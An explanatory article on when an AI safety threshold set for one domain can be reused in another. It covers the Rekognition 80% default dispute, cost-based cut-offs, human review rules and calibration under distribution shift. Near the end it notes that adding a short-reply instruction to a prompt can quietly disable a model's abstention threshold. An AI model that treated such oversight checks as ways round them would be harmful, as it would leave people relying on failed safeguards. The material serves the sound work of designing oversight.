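# When a safety threshold set for one use of AI can be reused in another with different stakes

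## What a safety threshold is, and what reusing one involves

A safety threshold determines when an AI system may act alone, when it must stop and when a person must check its work. For example, a photo app may add a name to a picture only above a certain score, and a hospital may let software propose a drug dose but require a pharmacist to confirm it. Each threshold is set for a domain, which is a setting with its own tasks, users, data and consequences of error. Software is easily reused in another domain, and its thresholds stay the same unless someone changes them. The stakes may be quite different there, because an error may do more harm, harm that nobody can undo, or harm to people who had no say in the software's use.

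Amazon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil-rights organisation, argued publicly about this in July 2018. The ACLU had used Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching service, to compare pictures of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photos. It left the service on its default setting, which reports a match when the score is 80% or higher. Rekognition wrongly matched 28 members to people in the arrest photos, according to the ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. Nearly 40% of the false matches were people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress.

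Amazon blamed the threshold setting. In a statement quoted by GCN, a trade publication for state and local government, a spokesperson called 80% acceptable for "photos of hot dogs, chairs, animals" but not for identifying people, and said that the company guided police towards at least 95%. A day later, Matt Wood, who managed AI products at AWS, recommended 99% in a blog post, extracts of which appear in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Wood thought 80% was good for a broad set of general uses but unsuitable for public safety. GeekWire reported that Amazon had also rerun the test at 99% against 850,000 faces and found no false matches. That supports Wood on false matches, but neither GeekWire nor GCN gives a figure for the correct matches that the 99% setting lost. A cut-off of 100% would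 also produce hardly any false matches, because it would return hardly any matches at all.

The ACLU replied, in *Members of Congress Demand Meeting With Amazon CEO*, that customers received 80% by default. Amazon gave them all this default without asking what they wanted Rekognition for, and its website showed the same 80% for verifying users by their faces. The ACLU of Northern California's *ACLU Comment on New Amazon Statement Responding to Face Recognition Technology Test* added that in June 2017 Amazon and the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, had published instructions for searching arrest photos at 85%. The ACLU did not believe that a better threshold would solve the problem, and it asked Congress for a moratorium on police use. Neither side defended 80% for police work, but they disagreed about who was responsible for changing it.

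Patrick Grother, who ran face-recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, told GCN that the job always falls to the end user. That is fair to expect of an agency with staff who can test such software, but optimistic for agencies without them. The default is still 80% after the dispute, according to *SearchFacesByImage*, AWS's technical reference for programmers. Police are now a special case because AWS's service terms include a moratorium on their use of face comparison in criminal investigations, with an exception for missing persons.

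### Scores, cut-offs and errors

Rekognition converts each face into a list of numbers, compares two lists and returns a similarity score between 0 and 100. AWS explains in *Rekognition face matching* that the customer, not the software, decides whether two pictures show the same person, by setting a cut-off, looking at the pictures, or both. A cut-off is the score at which a system starts to treat a case differently. A pair that scores 83 counts as a match if the cut-off is 80, but not if it is 99.

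A false positive is a wrong match that the system reports, like the 28 involving members of Congress. A false negative is a true match that the system misses. Raising the cut-off reduces false positives but increases false negatives. For example, Gizmodo found a correct identification with a score of 96.03 in a slide presentation by the Washington County sheriff's office. A 99% cut-off would have rejected it. No cut-off eliminates both kinds of error if the scores of true and false matches overlap.

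The share of reported matches that are correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of cases that have the condition the system is looking for. For example, face recognition software might find 90% of the people who are in a database and wrongly match 5% of those who are not, roughly the rate in the ACLU's test. If it searches for 1,000 people and 500 are in the database, it reports 450 correct matches and 25 wrong ones, so about 95% of its matches are right. If only 10 are in the database, the same software with the same cut-off reports 9 correct matches and about 50 wrong ones, so about 15% are right.

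The size of the search matters too. AWS cites a test by the laboratory iBeta in which, at a cut-off of 95, at least 99.99988% of non-matching pairs in every demographic group scored too low to count as a match. The group with the worst figure had about 1.2 false matches per million pairs, which is very good for checking one traveller against one passport. But a search through 25,000 arrest photos makes 25,000 comparisons, so at that error rate about three in a hundred searches for people who are not in the file would turn up a wrong match.

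None of these percentages is the chance that a given match is correct, although Amazon calls the score "confidence", which suggests that it is. A score has that meaning only if the system is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90 of every 100 matches scored at 90% are correct. The ACLU's result is hard to reconcile with good calibration. If at least four in five matches scored at 80% or above had been correct, the 28 wrong matches would have come with at least 112 correct ones, and at least a fifth of Congress would have had photos in the arrest file. AWS acknowledges in *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence* that even a 99% similarity does not guarantee a match. Each system also has its own scale, as the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, points out in *About-Face*, so an 80 from one vendor is not comparable to an 80 from another.

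Even within one system, a score can mean something different when the inputs change. AWS gives the example of two applications that use Rekognition to check people's identity. One unlocks a smartphone using sharp, well-lit selfies, and the other opens a building using blurrier pictures from a camera at the door. AWS expects their error rates to differ. A difference between the data used to tune a system and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift. The usual remedy is recalibration, which means refitting the scores or choosing a new cut-off with data from the new domain.

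A system can also abstain from a decision, usually so that a person makes it instead. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself, so a system that decides 740 cases out of 1,000 has a coverage of 74%. With a fixed threshold, coverage can change when the scores are rescaled. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied language models that grade answers, accepting a grade when the model's confidence was at least 0.5. The study then rescaled the confidences with data from other domains and kept the threshold at 0.5. The rescaling preserved the order of the cases, so the models were as good as before at telling strong grades from weak ones. But coverage fell from 74% to 37%, and the average penalty per decision rose from 0.507 to 0.728, on a scale where each abstention carries a penalty of 0.5.

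### Three things called thresholds

So far "threshold" has meant a confidence cut-off for individual cases. People also use the word for a rule that triggers human review. That rule can be a confidence cut-off too. For example, AWS lets customers send every Rekognition prediction below a chosen confidence to a reviewer. Its *Amazon Rekognition FAQs* describe an alternative in which reviewers get a random percentage of predictions, whatever the scores. A review rule can also depend on consequences instead of scores. The AWS service terms require a trained person to examine the evidence independently and make the decision whenever a law-enforcement agency's action on an identification could affect someone's civil liberties, however high the score.

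An oversight policy sets who reviews which outputs or actions, when, and with what power to stop them. It can change what cut-off is sensible. Washington County's sheriff's office told Gizmodo that it used no cut-off. According to the Project On Government Oversight, its system returned the five best candidates however poor they were, and the office said that its investigators could not take enforcement action on a candidate alone. Amazon had recommended a 99% cut-off, but Grother's comments to GCN suggest a defence of using none. After the shooting at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper in Maryland, the suspect would not give a name, and officials ran a photo through the state's face database. Grother said that when investigators are free to study each candidate, the cut-off can be set at practically zero. An agency with many searches and few people to check them needs a high one. "Police use"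 therefore covers at least two domains, and a single figure for both is a compromise. The defence of Washington County's practice also depends on its reviewers being willing to reject all five candidates.

Robots need a review rule with more than two outcomes. In *CATWAY*, Derner (2026) proposes a rule under which a robot carries out an instruction, asks about it or refuses it. Asking and refusing are both forms of abstention, but only asking brings in missing information, such as which of three types of bolt goes in the tray.

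In its remaining sense, a threshold applies to a whole model. Developers of the most advanced AI systems define levels of capability or risk at which they must add safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains OpenAI's two levels. A system with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A system with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards during development as well. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

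A safety threshold can be based on a model's capability or on the risk it poses. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and describes capability as a common proxy for it. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the developers' wording on cyberattacks and found that OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's level depends on how much extra harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Expected harm also varies with who gets access, so Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a factor that is 1 for public access through a developer's servers, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 when anyone can download the model.

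### Four things that can move to a new domain

Reusing a threshold can mean several things. The simplest is keeping the same number, such as using the photo app's threshold of 80 at the police station. The number is the easiest thing to copy, but it depends on everything described above, including the score scale, the quality of the pictures, the base rate, the size of the database and the people who check the results.

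An organisation might instead keep its error budget, the highest error rate it tolerates among the cases the system handles alone. *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (2026) shows that a system can stay within its budget in a new setting but stop being useful. The researchers chose cut-offs for a 5% budget on one cybersecurity dataset and reused them on another. The error rate stayed below 5% in all eight trials, but in the worst trial the system's coverage was 4.3%, meaning it passed all the other cases to people. When the researchers swapped the datasets, the reused cut-off did not reduce coverage, so whether a reused cut-off works can depend on which setting it was chosen for.

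A budget that counts all errors alike treats five wrong matches the same as five missed ones, although a wrong arrest and a lost lead are hardly equivalent. Some designers therefore start from the relative cost of each error and use a short formula to calculate the cut-off, which works if the scores are calibrated. Derner assigns a cost of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one, and presents these figures as a preference, not a measurement. An operator can apply such ratios at a new site without keeping the old cut-off. Even when the costs stay the same, a reused cut-off can fail if the scores are miscalibrated. *A Practical Framework for Flaky Failure Triage in Distributed Database Continuous Integration* (2026), which deals with software tests that fail erratically, derived one cut-off from fixed costs and kept it for new workloads.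 The cut-off performed poorly on raw scores because stated confidence differed from the observed frequency by about 34 percentage points on average. Well-chosen calibration improved the results.

Finally, an organisation can reuse the procedure for setting a threshold and get a new number from it. For Rekognition, AWS recommends collecting a representative set of image pairs, labelling each as a match or not, and trying higher and lower cut-offs "until satisfied". This would work for both holiday photos and passports, and AWS mentions 80 and 95 as examples of the cut-offs each might need. But a customer who hasn't decided how many errors to tolerate, or how bad each kind of error would be, has no way to tell when to be satisfied.

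The number, the error budget, the costs and the procedure should not always be reused together. Suppose a company installs its face-matching door locks in a second building with worse cameras. Letting in a stranger is as bad there as in the first building, so the costs may well carry over, but the number is in doubt because blurrier pictures change the scores. Now suppose the company instead starts using the cameras in the first building to pick out suspected thieves. The scores may mean the same as before, but the costs need to be reassessed because a false match now means an accusation. The company could follow the same procedure in both cases. Someone who knows only that the locks use a cut-off of 95 cannot tell these cases apart. A Rekognition search request would not show the difference either, because it has an optional field for the cut-off but none for the purpose of the search, the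 error budget or the costs.

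## Setting the cut-off from the costs of error

An organisation that knows the cost of each kind of error can calculate a cut-off for its new domain instead of copying the old one. The calculation is short, but it assumes that the scores are well calibrated, and they may no longer be after a distribution shift.

### Acting or holding back

Take a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. Treating a healthy patient is a false positive, with a cost of C_FP. Leaving a sick patient untreated is a false negative, with a cost of C_FN. Treatment is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. The expected cost of holding back is p × C_FN. Treatment is the better bet when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, and rearranging that gives

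p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If untreated disease is nine times as bad as needless treatment, the doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If needless treatment is nine times as bad instead, the cut-off is 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so the doctor doesn't have to put a monetary value on either harm. Conversely, a cut-off of t makes sense only if a false positive is t/(1 − t) times as bad as a false negative. Rekognition's scores aren't probabilities, but if they were, Amazon's default of 80% would suit a customer who thinks a wrong match is four times as bad as a missed one, and the 99% that Matt Wood recommended would suit a customer who thinks it is 99 times as bad.

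Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer made this kind of threshold familiar in medicine, notably with a 1980 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) gave a general version for machine learning that also allows for harm from correct decisions. For example, a drug has side effects even for patients who need it, so C_FN should be the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated minus the harm of treating that patient correctly.

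### Acting alone or asking for a check

Many systems have another option, which is to pass the case to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the rule for this in a 1970 paper on when pattern-recognition software should reject an input instead of classifying it. Say that a check costs R, an error that nobody catches costs L, and the system is right with probability p. Acting alone costs (1 − p) × L on average. A check costs R whatever happens, provided the reviewer catches every error, which is optimistic. So the system should act alone only when (1 − p) × L is less than R, which means

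p > 1 − R/L.

R/L is the largest chance of error worth leaving unchecked. If a check costs as much as the error it might prevent, checking is never worthwhile.

Adding a low-burden check can move cut-offs a long way. Pauker and Kassirer's article dealt with a similar choice between treating, withholding treatment and ordering a test. In the example above, if needless treatment counts as 1, untreated disease as 9 and a perfectly accurate test as 0.1, the doctor should treat without testing only when the probability of disease is above 0.9, send the patient home without testing only when it is below about 0.01, and test everybody in between. A patient with a 50% chance of the disease, who would have been given the drug if there were no test, is now tested first.

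The same is true of Derner's costs for a robot, which are 20 for an unsafe action and 4 for a needless refusal. A robot that can only act or refuse should act when it is at least 83% sure that the instruction is safe. If it can also ask a question, which always costs 1, it should be at least 95% sure before it acts without asking.

### One system, three cut-offs

The same system could tag products for an online shop, approve payments and set drug doses. A check costs £2 in each job, but the cost of an uncaught error varies (figures are illustrative).

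| Decision | Cost of an uncaught error (L) | Largest chance of error worth leaving unchecked (R/L) | Cut-off (1 − R/L) | Expected loss from one unchecked case at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product tag | £20 | 10% | 0.90 | £2 |
| Payment | £2,000 | 0.1% | 0.999 | £200 |
| Drug dose | £200,000 | 0.001% | 0.99999 | £20,000 |

The last column shows the effect of reusing the shop's cut-off on a borderline case. Skipping the check saves £2 in both settings. The average loss from skipping it is £2 in the shop, so it makes no difference there, but £20,000 in the hospital.

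Most cases above a cut-off are not borderline. Suppose 1,000 cases all score above 0.90 and average 0.98, so about 20 of them are wrong. Checking all 1,000 would cost £2,000. Left unchecked, the 20 errors would cost the shop £400, so it is right not to check. The same 20 errors would cost £40,000 in payments and £4 million in drug doses.

The shop would also lose money if it reused the hospital's cut-off, because it would send nearly every tag to a person for checking. For 1,000 tags with a confidence of 0.99, it would spend £2,000 on checks to prevent about ten errors that would cost £200 in total. The shop would notice this in its wage bill, but a hospital with a cut-off that is too low may not notice the problem until a dose harms someone.

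A figure like 0.99999 is also very hard to support with evidence. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 100,000, the hospital would need about 300,000 checked doses with no errors. Until then, following the formula means, in practice, checking every dose.

Higher stakes do not always mean a higher cut-off. If only a specialist team can check a payment, at £200 a time, the cut-off for payments is 1 − 200/2,000 = 0.90, the same as the shop's. Considering costs alone, an organisation can reuse a cut-off when R/L is the same in both domains, even if the sums of money are very different.

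### Stating the stakes in the prompt

Instead of calculating a cut-off, someone using a language model might describe the stakes in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), mostly from OpenAI, proposed something close to this for tests of language models. They argue that models guess partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score and might raise it.

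They propose adding a confidence target, t, to each question and instructing the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns an average of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points, which is more than zero exactly when p is greater than t. This is the doctor's formula again, with t/(1 − t) as the cost of a wrong answer and 1 as the cost of withholding a right one. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper incorrectly prints 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9. The drug-dose cut-off above would need a penalty of 99,999 points.

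Kalai and colleagues were designing exams for AI models. They say that penalties would ideally reflect real harm but call this "impractical", because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept arbitrary targets because they want to reward a model that can follow any target it is given. A developer could easily reuse such a model, moving it from the shop to the hospital by changing one number in the prompt.

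### How models responded in 2026

Several teams tested in 2026 whether models behave this way, and on the whole they do not do so reliably. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told models they would gain 1 point for a correct answer, lose up to 100 for a wrong one and score 0 for declining. At a penalty of 100, answering raises the expected score only above 99% confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the ten models tested abstained hardly more often as the penalty rose. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

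Perhaps a penalty is too indirect, since the model has to convert it into a cut-off. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) stated the cut-off in the prompt, varying it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, for 1,000 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o abstained more as the cut-off rose, but when its confidence was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a cut-off of about 46%, rather than 80%. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the cut-off reached 80%. The team generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a cut-off of 100%. Anyone who changes models when moving to a new domain would have to repeat that search.

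The OpenAI-led team ran its own test for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). It put 4,326 short factual questions to four frontier models, according to *Reproducing the experiments*, the notes that accompany the code. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports the results. All four models abstained more as the target rose, but at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 each scored worse than a model that never answers.

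Moon then looked at why abstention rises, using 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated target of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, abstention had little room to rise, and raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered it by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, abstention had plenty of room to rise, but the same increase in the target lowered it by 5.5 points. Someone who saw only the 91% could easily mistake the effect of the wording for caution about the stakes.

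Stating payoffs in the prompt can make a model somewhat more cautious. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) offered GPT-5 mini 1 point for a correct answer and 0.4 for abstaining, with a loss of 1 point for an error. Removing these payoffs from the prompt raised coverage from 56% to 76% and the share of answers that were wrong from 36% to 43%. But even with the payoffs, the model answered too often. They justify an answer only above 70% confidence, and only 64% of the answers it gave were right. The reward for abstaining also had a far larger effect than the penalty for errors. This is a problem for reuse, because moving to a domain with higher stakes mainly increases the harm from errors.

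The closest test of the review rule is in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026). Seven open models could answer each of 2,291 questions themselves or accept a score penalty to consult an expert, under 54 combinations of expert accuracy and penalty. At the highest penalty for waiting, a correct answer from the expert left the model with at most −0.5 points, while the model's own answer scored at least 0 even if it was wrong. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of cases. Introducing a small penalty made four of them consult the expert more often, by 12 to 14 percentage points.

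In a separate task with no questions to answer, the models picked the better option in only 58.5% to 69% of trials when they had to combine accuracy and cost themselves. They picked it in 83.4% to 99.7% of trials when You and colleagues supplied both expected scores, so reading the numbers was not the main problem.

### Keeping the cut-off outside the model

These failures are a good reason to have ordinary software compare the model's confidence with the cut-off. Wang and colleagues tried this with the confidence their ten models reported. On the hardest questions, it improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 mini's average rose from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale where never answering scores 0. But all ten still scored below 0 because their reported confidence was far higher than their accuracy justified.

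Moon corrected the confidence before applying an outside cut-off. Coverage then fell as it should when the cut-off rose, from 46% of questions at 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. This did not always work when the questions changed. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to a less familiar set, the 0.75 cut-off did worse than never answering.

An outside rule also helped in the consultation experiments, adding 0.18 to 0.27 points per question in a version with a stronger model as the expert. A rule that ignored the models' confidence on individual questions and used only each model's overall accuracy gave You and colleagues equally good results, so most of the gain seems to have come from doing the calculation at all.

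Training models to abstain has had mixed results. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate component to judge a model's answers. On one set of trivia questions, the share of questions answered rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the error rate among those answers fell from 23% to 14.5%. On a second set, the system still scored lower than it would have by never answering. Moon instead trained a model to follow stated cut-offs directly. It answered 17% of questions at a cut-off of 0.3 and 31% at 0.5, although a stricter cut-off should lead to fewer answers. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. A hospital using such a model could unknowingly disable its safety threshold by asking for short replies.

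Many of these models are small, and others are no longer the best available, so newer ones may do better. A developer can easily test a model by raising the stated number and checking whether the model abstains more often. Until a model passes that test, it is safer to set the cut-off in the surrounding software, which also gives other people a figure they can read and question.

### When nobody can agree on the price

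The £200,000 figure for a wrong dose is invented, and a real hospital would struggle to defend any figure. Some people object to putting a price on a death or a wrongful arrest at all, because doing so seems to permit an organisation to cause one if the savings are large enough.

The usual reply is that every cut-off already implies a price. Rearranging the review rule gives L = R/(1 − t), so a hospital with £2 checks that picks 0.999 because it seems careful has implicitly valued the harm of a wrong dose at £2,000. The calculation is worth doing because it exposes figures that nobody would defend, but it does not show that any particular price is fair to the patient. The complaint that real harms are impractical to price also has less force here than in exam design, because a hospital knows its application and its patients.

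People can also disagree about costs without anyone being confused. William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Benjamin Franklin later put the number at a hundred. If these are ratios of cost, the doctor's formula gives a cut-off of 0.91 for Blackstone and 0.99 for Franklin. More data about the software would not settle which ratio is right, and a vendor that supplies a default cut-off has already chosen one.

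Using a range of costs sometimes makes the disagreement harmless. If the shop's managers put the cost of a wrong tag anywhere between £10 and £40, the cut-off lies between 0.80 and 0.95. Whoever is right, they can leave tags that score above 0.95 alone and check those below 0.80, so they disagree only about the tags in between. For a drug dose, a range of £50,000 to £1 million gives cut-offs from 0.99996 to 0.999998, and a hospital that can't verify either cut-off should check every dose. A range helps less if many suspects score between Blackstone's cut-off and Franklin's, because someone with the authority to set the cut-off then has to choose one.

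### Losses that fall on other people

The organisation that saves R often doesn't bear L. A firm that pays the wrong account might lose £20 in staff time while its customer loses £2,000. If the firm counts only its own loss, the formula gives 0.90, and the shop's cut-off looks reusable. Counting everyone's losses would fix this, but the firm has little reason to do so unless the law or a contract makes it pay for them.

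Even a complete total of the harm from errors may not show who is harmed. In the ACLU's test, the false matches fell disproportionately on people of colour. A cut-off based on the average harm of a false match would be the same if the errors had fallen evenly. An operator therefore needs error rates for each affected group as well as the total, and it may decide that an unequal pattern is unacceptable even at the cut-off with the least total harm.

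### Losses that are permanent or arrive together

Expected cost also treats a permanent loss like a temporary one of the same size. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and better information may arrive, waiting has a value of its own. The cost of acting now should therefore include the lost chance to learn more.

Making the action reversible is often easier than arguing about the cut-off. If a bank holds each payment for a day and recovers the money from nine in ten wrong ones, the average loss per wrong payment falls from £2,000 to £200 and the cut-off falls from 0.999 to 0.99. A hospital has no equivalent for a drug that a nurse has already injected.

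Correlated errors are a more serious problem for the formula. If 10,000 doses each have a confidence of 0.99999 and the errors are independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one dose is wrong, and several wrong at once are very unlikely. But a faulty update that confuses milligrams with micrograms could make all 10,000 wrong together. If the chance of that is one in 100,000, the expected cost is £20,000, the same as with independent errors, but the harm if it happens is £2 billion. The formula gives the same cut-off in both cases. A higher cut-off may not help either, because the faulty software can report equally high confidence for every dose.

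Limiting the worst case works better here. The hospital could let a new version of the software handle only 50 doses before a pharmacist checks a sample. A bank could cap unreviewed payments at £10,000 a day, which caps the day's loss from them however confident the model is. Choosing which worst case to guard against is difficult, and it requires some judgement of what is plausible, because guarding against every conceivable case can rule out almost anything.

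### Decisions that no score can unlock

Some organisations take certain decisions out of the calculation altogether. AWS's civil-liberties rule for police, for example, applies at any score. Such a prohibition is better understood as a rule about who may decide than as the review rule with an infinite L. An infinite cost would give a cut-off of 1, which neither software nor human experts can reach, so it would forbid people from making the decision as well.

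Such a rule is easy to audit, and nobody can weaken it by quietly adjusting a cost estimate. But it does harm when software would have made fewer mistakes than the person, or when there is no time to wait for a person. AWS exempts missing-persons cases from its ban on police face comparison, so it seems to accept that the ban should not be total. In those cases, a missed match may well be worse than a false one.

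## Testing whether scores keep their meaning in the new domain

Suppose the online shop lends its tagging software to a second shop, which sells car parts. A check still costs £2 and a wrong tag £20, so the second shop also needs to be at least 90% sure of a tag before leaving it unchecked. But many car parts look alike, and only 70% of the tags that score 0.90 there are correct, so a score of 0.90 no longer means the shop can be 90% sure. Leaving one of these tags unchecked saves £2 but costs £6 on average.

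### Three kinds of shift

In an input shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for any given input stays the same, as with the blurrier camera at the door of a building. With x for the input and y for the correct answer, P(x) changes and P(y|x) does not. A perfect model would stay well calibrated, because it would already assign suitably lower confidence to blurry pictures. Real models have often been trained on few such pictures and can be overconfident about them. Calibration can also worsen when only the mix of familiar cases changes. A system that is overconfident on hard cases and underconfident on easy ones may look well calibrated on average until the hard ones become more common. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) report that a single cut-off exceeded its error budget in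 up to 47% of trials after a mild change in the mix of groups.

In a base-rate shift, the condition the system is meant to detect becomes more or less common, but cases with and without it look the same as before. Researchers usually call this label shift. *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) defines it as a change in P(y) while P(x|y) stays fixed.

The remaining possibility is that the correct output for a given input changes, which means P(y|x) changes. For example, a company might use software to sort receipts into tax-deductible and non-deductible expenses. If it takes the software to a country with different tax rules, the same receipt for a client lunch may need the opposite label.

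A move to a new domain can involve all of these at once, and a drop in accuracy does not show which one caused it. Identifying the cause matters because a short formula can correct for a base-rate shift.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose a bank uses software to score payments for fraud. In its home market, 10% of payments are fraudulent and the scores are well calibrated, so out of every 100 payments that score 0.90, 90 are fraudulent and 10 are honest. The bank then starts using the software in a market where only 1% of payments are fraudulent. Fraud is a tenth as common there, so the same volume of payments includes 9 frauds with that score instead of 90. Honest payments are slightly more common, at 99% instead of 90%, so there are 11 with that score instead of 10. Since 9 of these 20 payments are fraudulent, a score of 0.90 now means a 45% chance of fraud.

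The general rule is easiest to write in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old base rate).

Here the old odds are 0.90/0.10, or 9. The base-rate odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so the odds for every score must be divided by 11. That gives new odds of 9/11, which is a probability of 0.45 again. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the same correction for medical scores. The bank can rescale every score this way and keep its cut-off at 0.90, or leave the scores alone and raise the cut-off to 0.99, because odds of 99 divided by 11 are 9. If it does neither, more than half of the payments it blocks at a score of 0.90 will be honest.

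The correction only works if the original scores were calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) warns that classifiers are often overconfident and need calibrating first. Suppose that only 80% of the payments scoring 0.90 in the home market were frauds. The true odds of fraud there were 4 to 1, so in the new market they are 4 to 11, a probability of about 27%. The formula would still give 45%, so an error of 10 percentage points in the home market becomes an error of 18 in the new one.

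The bank also needs to know the base rate of fraud in the new market, which it can sometimes estimate without labelling any payments. If the software flags 90% of frauds and 5% of honest payments, and it flags 5.85% of all payments in the new market, the base rate must be 1%. But this estimate and the correction both assume that frauds look the same in the two markets, and that honest payments do too. Criminals who have learned what the software flags would break that assumption.

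No similar formula works when the correct answers change. In a base-rate shift, each type of case looks the same as before and only the proportions are unknown, so the new scores are enough to work them out. With the receipts, the new country might disallow lunches, taxis, or both, and the software would produce the same scores in each case, so nobody could tell from the scores which rules had changed. Someone has to supply the new answers, either by labelling receipts under the new rules or by writing the rules into the software.

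### Calibration and ranking

Even after a correction, a cut-off may be useless, because it needs good ranking as well as calibration. Ranking is good when correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. If a model gives every answer a score of 0.70 and 70% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated, but no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Another model might give all its right answers 0.99 and all its wrong ones 0.97. If it is often wrong, it is badly overconfident, but a cut-off of 0.98 would still catch every error.

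Researchers usually measure calibration by grouping cases with similar scores and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The result is called the expected calibration error, and 0 is perfect. For ranking they use the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

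Rescaling can greatly improve calibration, but it does little for ranking because it normally keeps cases in the same order. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) rescaled the probabilities that language models assign to their own words in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, the average calibration error fell from 0.197 to 0.069, while the AUROC, which measures ranking, went from 0.655 to 0.647.

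If wrong answers score as high as right ones, raising the cut-off removes both in equal proportion, so the system handles fewer cases but makes mistakes on the same share of them. A score can work in one subject and barely work in another, even when a buyer might think of both as one domain. In *When an LLM is apprehensive about its answers*, Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues (2025) tested open models on multiple-choice questions and found that the same measure of uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.73 for biology and 0.55 for maths, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A homework app that added maths to its biology questions would have very little to base a cut-off on for the maths.

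### Tests in which cut-offs failed

Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that models' estimates of their own uncertainty get worse when the data differ from the training data (distribution shift). In 2020, Amita Kamath, Robin Jia and Percy Liang found the same problem in systems that decide which questions to answer.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, trained small models on about 1,000 sentences from US company filings to pick out the names of people, organisations and places. They fixed the settings on filings and then tested the models on about 300 sentences each from new filings, financial news and general tweets. One of their confidence scores was the average probability a model gave each piece of its output. Its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.839 on filings, 0.661 on news and 0.626 on tweets.

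The output format is a likely reason. The models answered in a rigid layout, and most of the output was brackets and labels that they could predict almost perfectly whatever the text was about. The average therefore stayed above 0.9 on tweets even when the answer was wrong. A score that covered only the words of each name held up better, going from 0.801 on filings to 0.690 on news and 0.721 on tweets.

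Zheng and colleagues also ran the model five times on each sentence and counted how often it found the same name. This score was much better calibrated than the others, but on both news and tweets, the names with the most agreement were less reliable than names with somewhat less. The model had wrongly picked the same prominent capitalised words in every run. A cautious operator who chose this score for its calibration and set a very high cut-off would have kept these less reliable names and dropped more reliable ones.

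Abstention was still valuable on company filings, the kind of text the models were trained on. Keeping the 40% of filing sentences with the highest scores cut the share containing an error from 34.3% to below 2%. On news, the share fell from 58.8% to between about 15% and 25%, but only when the model handled few sentences. On tweets, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and none of the scores isolated a useful number of error-free ones. The models were tiny by current standards, and general tweets are an extreme test for models trained on company filings, so these figures are weak evidence of how often cut-offs fail in practice.

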